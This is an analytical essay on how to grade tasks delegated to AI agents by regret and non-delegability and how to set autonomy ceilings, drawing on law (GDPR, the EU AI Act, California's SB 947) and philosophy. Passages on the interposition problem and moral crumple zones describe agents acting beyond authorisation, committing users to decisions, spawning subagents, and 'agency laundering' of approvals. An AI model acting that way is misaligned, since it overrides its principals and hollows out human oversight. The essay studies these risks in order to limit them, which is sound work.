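# Risk classes for tasks delegated to AI agents: regret, non-delegability and limits on autonomy

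## What regret, non-delegability and an autonomy ceiling mean

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as opening files, sending messages, running code or placing orders. A delegated task is a piece of work that a person or organisation gives an agent to do on their behalf. Whoever deploys the agent must decide how freely it may act on each task. One way is to sort tasks into risk classes, which are groups of tasks whose failure would matter to a similar degree and in a similar way, and to set an autonomy ceiling for each class. The ceiling is the most independence an agent may have on tasks in that class.

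An AI assistant in a company office may search the shared drive for a contract and open it without asking anyone. It may write an email to a client, but it needs its user's consent to send it. If a manager is considering dismissing an employee, the assistant may collect the attendance records and draft a letter, but the manager makes the decision. The same software does all of this work and may be equally good at it. The limits differ because the tasks differ in how much people would regret a failure and in whether a person must stay responsible whatever the agent can do.

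The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which stresses language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The difference matters little for setting limits, because under either definition the system can change something outside the conversation.

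### Regret as a quantity

In everyday speech regret is a feeling. Decision theorists use the word for a gap: how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice available in the same circumstances. Let s stand for the state of the world, meaning everything relevant that the chooser does not control, and let u(a, s) stand for the utility, or value, of taking option a in that state. Then

regret(a, s) = (max over a′ of u(a′, s)) − u(a, s)

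where a′ ranges over every option on the menu. Regret is zero when the choice was the best one available, and it is never negative.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) gives the example of a baker's robot that falls down the stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client will not. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and count the broken ones before choosing. The last two columns show the regrets calculated from the paper's utilities.

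| Option | Utility if one is broken | Utility if ten are broken | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Checking is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest possible regret is about half that of either other option, so a chooser who wants to keep the worst-case regret small will check. A chooser who has probabilities for the two states can instead calculate each option's expected regret by multiplying its regret in each state by that state's probability and adding the results. Ranking options by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Checking has the lowest expected regret only if the two states are almost exactly equally likely. If the chance of ten broken cupcakes is 51 per cent,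 going back is better.

An approval step, where an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts, resembles the robot's check. It delays the agent every time, including the many times when nothing is wrong, but it limits how badly things can go. Whether the delay is worthwhile can therefore depend on which version of regret one uses. Someone who looks at the worst case will want approval steps that someone who trusts a probability estimate would drop.

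Regret also depends on which other options were available. Suppose the robot had a fourth option, worth 8,000 if ten cupcakes are broken and nothing otherwise. The worst-case regret of checking would rise to 12,999, while that of going back would stay at 10,000. Going back would now rank above checking, although neither option's payoffs had changed. Delegated tasks are usually compared with a person doing or checking the work, which is only fair if such a person is available. If a server fails at three in the morning and would realistically stay down until nine otherwise, a clumsy repair by an agent may carry very little regret. Regret also depends on whose utility goes into the formula, since a wrongful dismissal may harm the employee far more than the company.

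*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separately lists three properties of a task that are close to regret, including uncertainty and criticality. Uncertainty includes the probability that the task will succeed. An assistant that opens the wrong contract one time in five fails often, but each failure wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Criticality covers how severe the consequences are if the task goes badly. Regret instead compares the outcome with the best available alternative. If an agent loses a third of a portfolio in a market crash, the loss is severe, but its choice of investment carries no regret if every permitted investment fell as far.

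The last related concept is reversibility, which is how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo an action's effects. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one externally, which nobody can take back. Reversibility often lowers regret, because an undone mistake leaves a smaller loss, but it doesn't determine regret. Sending a client the same thank-you note twice is irreversible but nearly harmless. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe an ExxonMobil agent that finds and fills gaps in drilling-sensor data. They class its repairs as reversible but still want a person watching, because a badly run repair job can corrupt the data pipelines downstream.

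Regret in this sense also differs from delegation regret, the term *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) uses for users' discomfort when an agent has acted without authorisation, even if they rate its work highly. The formula captures that discomfort only if u assigns value to being asked in itself.

### Doing, deciding and answering for the result

Someone who delegates a task can hand over the work, the authority to decide, or the duty to answer for what happens. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as sub-tasks, which raises the question of who is accountable. In the dismissal case, the assistant does much of the work, but the manager makes the decision and must explain it to the employee. In the client email case, the assistant writes the email and makes most of the small decisions about wording, and the user decides whether to send it.

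Work and authority are fairly easy to delegate to software, but accountability for the result is harder to delegate. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that this is because a human operator knows that their conduct today can affect their own future, which helps keep the arrangement stable before anything goes wrong. When an AI system fails, other people investigate, change its permissions and deal with whoever was harmed, but the process that selected the action bears no consequences.

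*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds the same separation into a scheme of digital credentials. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice is the accountable owner of a trading agent and may allow it to trade up to $50,000 during a set period, after which the permission lapses.

A task is non-delegable if a person must decide it, or remain answerable for it, however capable the agent is. The natural reading is that a particular person must be able to give reasons for the decision and must have been in a position to decide otherwise. Someone who learns of the outcome from a log meets neither condition. A looser reading would make every task non-delegable, since some person or company answers for whatever an agent does. Even at the top of Zheng and colleagues' scale, where agents make and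 carry out decisions without human intervention, the organisation that gave them the authority remains accountable. On the narrower reading, an agent may help with the work, but a person must make the decision. Whether a given task, such as dismissal, is non-delegable is a matter for law and moral argument, and measurements of the agent's performance do not settle it.

A task can be low in regret and still non-delegable. In a local election that one candidate is winning by thousands of votes, a single ballot won't change the result, but the voter must still cast it personally, even if an agent could predict their choice perfectly. A company's nightly backup is high in regret but delegable. If it has been failing unnoticed and a disk crashes, the company may lose years of records, but nobody is owed a human decision about copying files. The company might reasonably want months of tests before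 leaving backups entirely to an agent, whereas no amount of testing would make the ballot delegable.

### Five levels of autonomy

Limiting autonomy requires a scale for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
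|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but carries out none without approval | Plans and directs the whole of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Shares the work, edits the plan, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | Gives feedback, preferences and direction |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, resolves obstacles, approves or refuses |
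| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and deals with obstacles alone | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off |

Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The study, which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of automation, from fully manual work to a machine that does the whole task unaided.

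On the five-level scale, the office assistant searches for documents at or near level 5 and sends emails at level 4. The dismissal belongs at level 1. At level 4, a manager would still have to click "approve", but the agent would already have framed the question and chosen an answer, and the manager could only allow or stop it. That is not enough if the manager must be the one who decides. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend level 4 for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, and level 1 for expert, high-stakes work in which an absent user would raise problems of accountability or law.

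They also point out a weakness of level 4. The agent is supposed to seek approval before consequential actions, but it may struggle to identify them reliably. Risk classes partly solve this because people decide in advance that, say, every email to a client counts as consequential.

The scale measures only autonomy. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Removing a tool is therefore another way to limit harm, and it can sometimes replace lowering the autonomy level.

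### Capability, permission and the candidate ceiling

Capability is what an agent can do, and permission is what the people in charge of it allow. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy while its abilities stay fixed: a very able agent works at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a review procedure for a large company. Reviewers grade the system's capability on five steps, and the grade sets an upper bound on its autonomy. They then weigh potential impact, reversibility, accountability and safeguards, and choose an allowed level at or below that bound. (Their allowed levels are not the same as the five user roles. The second permits advice only, the third permits action under supervision.)

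Two ExxonMobil systems illustrate the result. The sensor-data agent is capable enough for the fourth allowed level, but the company runs it at the third, where a human supervisor approves consequential repairs. Another system, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, could work at the third level, but the company restricts it to advice. Judging its findings takes an engineer's expertise, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is very hard to correct once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues describe their own employer's practice and leave evaluation across applications to future work. The two cases are good evidence that an organisation can apply the separation, but not yet evidence of how many failures it prevents.

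The idea that capability caps permission depends on what capability means. Zheng and colleagues limit the simplest systems to the lowest allowed level in their table, but they write elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, as with the unsupervised calculator. These statements are consistent only if capability means competence at the task in hand. If it meant general ability, the cap would forbid some safe automation.

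An autonomy ceiling is the highest level of autonomy permitted for a whole risk class. The active level, which applies at a given moment, can be anywhere at or below the ceiling. A company whose ceiling for client emails is level 4 might start a new assistant at level 2, raise it after a quiet month and lower it again after a complaint. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires each team to keep a register of what it has delegated, the autonomy tier, the reason and the performance record. It treats lowering a tier as routine, on the grounds that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to increase delegation without reducing it again. The level can also change from one action to the next. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent has a "delegation envelope", a set of authorised actions. It acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary,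 and escalates or abstains outside. The more severe an action's effects could be, the more confident the system must be that the action is authorised.

An autonomy ceiling based only on a task's class is provisional. The class reflects how much a failure would matter, but not how often this particular agent fails, whether a stranger's message can mislead it, or what happens in the minutes after a mistake. Those facts depend on the agent and its surroundings, and they change. Feng and colleagues recognise this in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the maximum autonomy level for one agent with a given model, set of tools and environment. A single new tool could invalidate the certificate. If a task has a class ceiling and the agent has a certificate, the lower limit has to apply.

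If regret was the reason for a candidate ceiling, evidence can raise or lower it. An assistant that keeps choosing the wrong recipient should drop below level 4 for client emails. If the mail system holds every message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, sending becomes partly reversible, which may justify level 5 for routine replies. Zheng and colleagues would allow similar changes for their sensor-data agent, which they consider fit for either advice or supervised action. The company could move between the two as its means of rolling back errors mature or conditions worsen. For the dismissal, evidence can only lower the ceiling. If the assistant misreads attendance records, the manager should stop using it even for drafts, but a flawless record at drafting would not justify letting it make the decision.

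## Why some tasks must keep a responsible person

Law and moral philosophy give several reasons for keeping a person in charge of a task such as dismissing an employee. Some of these reasons require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person can review it, or that a person or company pays for the damage.

One way to sort these reasons is to ask which would remain if the agent never made a mistake at the task. Any reason that would remain makes the task non-delegable in the strict sense. The others are concerns about errors, which evidence about a particular agent can address, as it can for any ceiling based on regret. No agent is that reliable, but the test is useful because people often confuse the two kinds of reason.

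### Liability that stays behind when the work moves

Under common law, someone with a "non-delegable duty" may delegate the work but remains liable if it is done negligently. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Someone who hires a competent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence, but the court held that the council responsible for the school would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent.

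Lord Sumption's judgment confines the duty to cases that meet five conditions. First, the injured person is a child, a patient or someone else who especially depends on the defendant's protection. Second, a relationship that existed before the accident put that person in the defendant's care. Third, the person had no say in how the defendant carried out its obligations. Fourth, the defendant handed a contractor part of the care it had taken on. Fifth, the contractor was negligent in giving that care.

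So the council could hand over the whole lesson but would remain liable for it. A duty of this kind does not limit an agent's autonomy. A hospital that owed it could let an agent monitor patients at level 5 and would remain answerable to them. The last condition is hard to apply to software, which is not a legal person and cannot itself be negligent. If an agent's choice injured a patient, a court would have to find negligence in the people who built, configured or supervised the agent, or else extend the doctrine. The duty would still exist if the agent never erred, but nobody would have cause to sue under it.

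Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that under the law of agency, an agent, meaning a person who acts on behalf of another (the principal), normally cannot appoint a subagent. An agent may do so only if they reasonably believe, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if an emergency forces them to protect the principal's interests when the two cannot communicate. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, so work can be delegated repeatedly while each agent remains responsible to whoever appointed them.

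AI agents do not fit into this chain. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's standard summary of the rules, only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities with legal capacity can be agents. If one AI agent starts another to finish a job, neither can owe anybody anything, so responsibility has to rest with the person or company that started the first one. Kolt doubts that conventional agency law can fully solve these problems. An employer can also consent to the whole chain in advance, so the rule against subagents limits only unauthorised delegation and does not identify tasks that nobody may delegate.

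### What European law keeps for people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, comes closer to reserving some decisions for people. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

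An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A lender that qualifies for the contract exception may therefore use software alone to decide, as long as a rejected applicant can have a human review the decision.

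The Court of Justice of the EU considered what counts as a decision, and when it rests "solely" on a machine, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will meet their payment obligations. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only passed on information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would owe the applicant no explanation. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

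The ruling matters for any arrangement in which an agent makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. If an assistant scores employees' attendance and managers nearly always follow the score, the assistant may be the one deciding, whatever the company's procedures say. European data protection authorities had similarly said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

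Article 14 of the EU AI Act, "Human oversight", reserves less for people than one might expect. It applies to high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and dismissal decisions. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

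None of this requires a person to make each decision. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

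### California's rule on dismissals

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other information such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer must disregard any output that the reviewer cannot confirm, or judges to be wrong, misleading or incomplete.

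National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave, the employer cannot base a dismissal on the flag.

The statute thus provides for human review of the system's output, with a veto, but does not require a manager to form a view before seeing that output. An earlier version required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to a June 2026 committee analysis for the California Legislature. The final text lets the reviewer check the output against the same data that produced it, and a reviewer who saw only the timecards would probably agree with the software. The statute also does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the score was one factor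 among several and skip the corroboration. *SCHUFA* involved much the same dispute.

California passed a stronger rule for medicine at the same time. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. AI can advise the professional, who has to make the decision.

None of the main rules mentions autonomy levels, but each is compatible with only some of the levels on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. The last column below is an interpretation.

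| Rule | What it keeps for a person or organisation | Highest level it seems to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delegable duty of care | Liability | 5 |
| GDPR Article 22, general rule | The decision | 3, or 4 if the approver really weighs each case |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | A review if the affected person asks | 5 |
| AI Act Article 14 | The power to monitor, override and stop | 4, or 5 with a way to reverse the agent's actions |
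| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Confirmation by two people | 4 |
| California SB 947 | A review, with a veto over the output | 4, if the approver examines the evidence |

Any reason for placing dismissal at level 1, where the manager directs all the work, must come from outside these statutes.

None of the rules exempts accurate systems, so all of them would bind even a company that owned a perfect agent, but the reasons behind them differ. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a legislature that believed those risks had gone could consistently drop the requirement. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced California's SB 947, as saying that AI systems are prone to errors and bias, which is an argument about reliability. He also said that no worker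 should ever be fired by a "robo boss", which sounds like an objection even to an accurate system. A statute can make a task non-delegable without settling which of these reasons justifies it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) gave the philosophical debate its name. Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of a conventional machine usually meets both conditions, or is at fault for not meeting them. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour in ways neither its maker nor its operator can predict. If it then injures someone, it seems unjust to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional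 ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

Some scholars doubt that the responsibility gap exists or that it matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises the main replies. Königs holds that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Tigard turns to forward-looking responsibility, which means putting things right. Goetze argues that people can take vicarious responsibility for systems with which they are "morally entangled", much as parents answer for what their children do. Danaher narrows the problem to criminal law, where people who want to punish someone may find no proper target.

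A perfect agent would close Matthias's gap, because there would be no wrongful injury to answer for. But in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the lack of anyone to blame from a gap in public accountability, which opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who exercise power over them. This second gap could remain even if the agent made no errors. If an official cannot explain a refusal of benefits, the claimant does not learn the reason for it, even when the refusal is correct.

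The argument is therefore strongest for tasks in which someone has a right to an explanation from a person, and weak for tasks like the nightly backup. It also doesn't yet show that the person who explains a decision must be the one who made it.

### Control without a person at every decision

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) think a person can keep responsibility without making each decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on its meaning. The paper gives two conditions for such control.

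The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, software that recommends dismissals would have to treat protected leave differently from unexplained absence, and to do so because the difference matters to the people in charge. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects.

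A system that acts entirely alone could meet both conditions, while a manager who approves a system's proposals one by one without understanding how it reaches them might fail the second. Control, on this account, therefore does not depend on frequent approval, and the account is compatible in principle with level 5.

An agent that always responded correctly to moral reasons would satisfy the tracking condition by definition. The tracing condition would still require a person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. This requirement is modest, since a person at the design stage could meet it. In a large company, though, it may be hard to find anyone who qualifies, because knowledge of the software and of dismissals is split between the engineers and the personnel department.

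### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which covers how states should govern with digital systems, requires a person at the moment of decision for a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Examples include bail, welfare eligibility and child protection.

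Engin and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability. People can make a system answerable by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility for using authority, and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They also argue that authority is legitimate only if it can be traced through an unbroken chain to the people it governs. They hold that authorisation is a relationship between human beings, so a chain that ends in software has not been traced to anyone. They conclude that for decisions in the core, a human must be present in the act of deciding, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

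Engin and colleagues hold that the non-delegable core would remain even if AI agents performed perfectly, so their case doesn't depend on people making better decisions than machines. They contrast this view with that of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues think better performance even makes the problem worse, because an official finds it harder to disagree with a system that is usually right, and an official who always defers has in effect delegated the decision.

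They answer three objections. The first is that humans write the rules the software works within, so its decisions are human decisions. They reply that the non-delegable core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate, and that people who write rules do not thereby make the decision in a case they did not anticipate. The second is that another AI system could check the first, but this lengthens the chain without ending it in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves the outputs and does not settle who answers for them.

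The paper's own account of how government used to work weakens the reply about rules. Ministers were personally responsible for decisions that civil servants made under their authority, though they were absent from nearly all of them and could not have anticipated every case. A critic may say that if ministers could be responsible for those decisions, they can also be responsible for decisions made by AI agents. Engin and colleagues can answer that everyone in the old chain of responsibility was a person whom someone could discipline or remove. The case for a human decider then depends on whether it matters that the decider can be sanctioned when the minister already can be. People who think a minister's resignation is enough accountability will not accept that a human must make the decision.

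The paper's main illustration is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government progressively removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that automation can obscure responsibility. But because the notices were also wrong, it cannot show that correct notices issued without review would have been illegitimate.

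The boundary of the core also needs work. A task has to meet only one of the criteria, so the mention of irreversible consequences, read literally, would cover even trivial acts, such as a public office posting the same leaflet twice. Engin and colleagues leave setting the boundary in particular fields to later research. They also recognise a second, collective level of the core, for patterns that no single decision reveals. For example, one content-moderation decision may matter little, while millions of them narrow public debate. At that level they require continuous monitoring and correction, which still allows software to make each decision.

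Requiring a human decider can lead to worse decisions, as the thought experiment shows. Suppose a perfect agent would grant bail in exactly the right cases and a judge would get one in ten wrong. Some people would then stay in jail because the law required a judge. Engin and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that declining to use a system that would materially improve outcomes also fails the public. Whether this harm is acceptable probably depends on the decision, and requiring a person is easier to defend for bail than for granting a small benefit.

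The argument only partly helps with the office assistant, because a private employer does not exercise the coercive power of a state. Dismissal would fall within the core only if a fundamental right were at stake, or if the argument about moral judgement that cannot be specified also applied to private authority.

### Personal authorship

The arguments so far are about protecting the people affected by a decision. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, is about the person who delegates. An agent "interposes" itself between a user and the world. A user who tells an agent to handle the week's inbox has authorised it to reply to messages. If it then commits the user to a financial arrangement or a public position, the user is formally the author of a decision that the agent made.

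Valente sorts actions by whether they can be undone, how large their consequences are, how much they express who the user is ("identity valence"), and whether there is time for a person to review them. Actions that are fully irreversible and have high identity valence form his non-delegable core. His examples are starting or ending important relationships, irrevocable financial commitments above a threshold the user sets, high-stakes public statements, irreversible medical decisions, and legal filings or contracts. For these, neither the agent's capability nor the user's consent would make autonomous action acceptable.

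Some tasks should stay with a person even if an agent could do them perfectly. Suppose an assistant could predict with certainty that its user would propose marriage, and in which words. Most people would still think something had gone wrong if the assistant sent the proposal. A proposal is valuable partly because the person makes it themselves, and even a perfectly accurate assistant can't replace that.

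The examples are less convincing than the idea. Starting a relationship is seldom irreversible, and an expensive irrevocable purchase may have nothing to do with the buyer's identity. The financial threshold is also hard to reconcile with the claim that consent is irrelevant, since a user who sets it high enough has consented to almost everything. In a reply to a commenter, Valente adds the creation of sub-agents to the core and rates its identity valence as maximal. That rating would cover even starting a second program to compare train times, which hardly defines who the user is. The common-law rule that Kolt describes is more plausible, because it lets the principal agree to subagents in advance.

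Existing law also lets people delegate more than Valente would. Under a power of attorney, one person can authorise another to sell their house. Some legal limits do fit his idea. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, does not permit anyone to consent to a marriage on another person's behalf. But if a human attorney may sign an ordinary contract and an AI agent may not, the more likely reason is that the attorney can be held accountable for misconduct, rather than that signing is part of who the client is. The authorship argument seems sound for a small group of intimate or expressive acts. For the rest of the list, the main reason to keep a person responsible is regret or accountability. Valente's proposal is conceptual and includes no data, so it does not show where users themselves would draw the line.

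### The person who only absorbs the blame

Any rule that makes a named person responsible for a decision can turn that person into a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technical system and the organisation behind it escape blame.

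One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had mostly been supervising automation immediately had to fly the aircraft with confusing information. In both cases, human error became a large part of the public story.

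An approval step can create the same position. Valente describes two ways this might happen. If an agent asks permission for everything, the user may tire and start approving requests without reading them. Or the interface may make refusal so awkward, through its timing or the way it frames the options, that the user consents while the agent effectively decides. He calls this "agency laundering". In both cases, the log will show a human approval. User studies are needed to show how well people review agents' requests in practice, but a manager with one afternoon to review two hundred proposed dismissals plainly can't consider each one carefully.

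The usual reply is that the objection applies only to sham control. European law includes some of the conditions for real control, since it calls for people with the competence and authority to change the outcome. Those people also need time and access to independent evidence, and California's final text is weak on access to evidence. If an organisation cannot meet these conditions, for instance because the agent acts too fast, naming someone as responsible will not help, and it has to slow the agent down or not delegate the task to it.

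Another reply is that the person who decides need not be the one who pays. The non-delegable duty in *Woodland* put liability on the council, which had chosen to use a contractor and could insure against the risk. The same approach to agents would spare the employee who clicked "approve". It is a good answer to Elish's complaint about blame, but it would not satisfy Engin and colleagues, since a company can pay compensation without having a human make the decision. Their objection would remain even if the agent were perfect and there were no blame to absorb, because the employee who clicked "approve" would still not have decided anything.

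### An impossibility theorem

Elish is concerned with responsibility that lands on the wrong person. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that under some conditions it cannot land properly on anyone. They model people and AI agents as a network in which some members influence others, and they treat accountability as a way of dividing responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. The shares may go to AI agents as well as to people. A legitimate division must meet four conditions:

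- *Attributability.* Only those who causally affected the outcome receive a share.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic system and the system adapts. The smallest such loop has n members. Each AI agent has an executive autonomy, the share of its actions that fall outside human approval, and an epistemic autonomy, the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops.

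Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, so by attributability only they can receive shares. The more autonomous the agents are, the less anyone in the loop can foresee, and Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a limit of 1 − Λ on each member's foresight. By the foreseeability condition no share can be larger than that. All n shares together therefore come to at most n(1 − Λ), while completeness requires them to reach 1. The conditions contradict each other whenever

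Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold, called the accountability horizon, is two-thirds. In the paper's invented trading system, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137 and all the responsibility can be assigned. If Λ rises to 0.700, the maximum falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. Audits and oversight boards cannot restore that tenth because they do not change the agents' autonomy. The theorem does not apply where there is no loop, for instance where officials review an AI system's drafts and the system does not adapt to their responses within the same round of decisions.

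The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, though small departures from this change the result only slightly. It requires that feedback settle into a single equilibrium, that the network stay fixed during the analysis, and that causal influence and foresight go together. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 random networks, and the results matched the formula. They note that this checks the model's internal consistency and is not evidence about deployed systems.

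The foreseeability condition is the hardest to accept. Suppose someone drives home drunk, with a one per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, and kills one. The condition caps the driver's responsibility at one per cent, so completeness fails unless other people can take the remaining 99 per cent, even though no AI is involved. Most people would say that the driver is fully responsible for having taken the risk. The example also casts doubt on the paper's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon, because the proof relies on the members' foresight adding up to at least one.

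The proof of the limit on foresight also has a flaw. It infers how probable an outcome can seem to one member from how much information that member has about another's beliefs, but the first does not always depend on the second. If an agent gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, a person who has no idea how it reasons can still expect the right answer with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent were perfect, its successes would be entirely foreseeable however independent its beliefs were. A high Λ alone therefore cannot establish that nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

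Tibebu and Shemtaga consider relaxing completeness so that only a fraction γ of the responsibility must be assigned to someone. This would raise the threshold to 1 − γ/n but would not remove the impossibility. They think a better solution may be to hold groups responsible as groups, and they point out that the contradiction disappears in traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, where responsibility is collective from the start. Tort law offers a more conventional solution, since it often makes one party liable for an entire loss without measuring that party's foresight. In *Woodland*, the court held that the council would be liable for the contractor's negligence, even though the council did not run the swimming lesson and had no particular reason to expect an accident.

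## Published schemes that sort tasks and limit autonomy

An organisation that wants to limit its agents needs a procedure that grades tasks and sets a limit for each grade. Researchers and companies have published several such procedures, most of them in 2026.

None of the best-developed published schemes sorts tasks by regret and non-delegability under those names, though the literature is young and scattered, and such a scheme may exist. *Assistant or Actor?* uses "regret" to mean users' discomfort, and its five tasks are test material for a study of students. *The Interposition Problem* has a non-delegable core but doesn't measure regret. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls many tasks "not delegable" in a different sense, because the agent would need sensitive information and may not recognise without clear instructions that a task should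 stay with its user. This is a worry about errors, since a perfect agent would keep the information safe.

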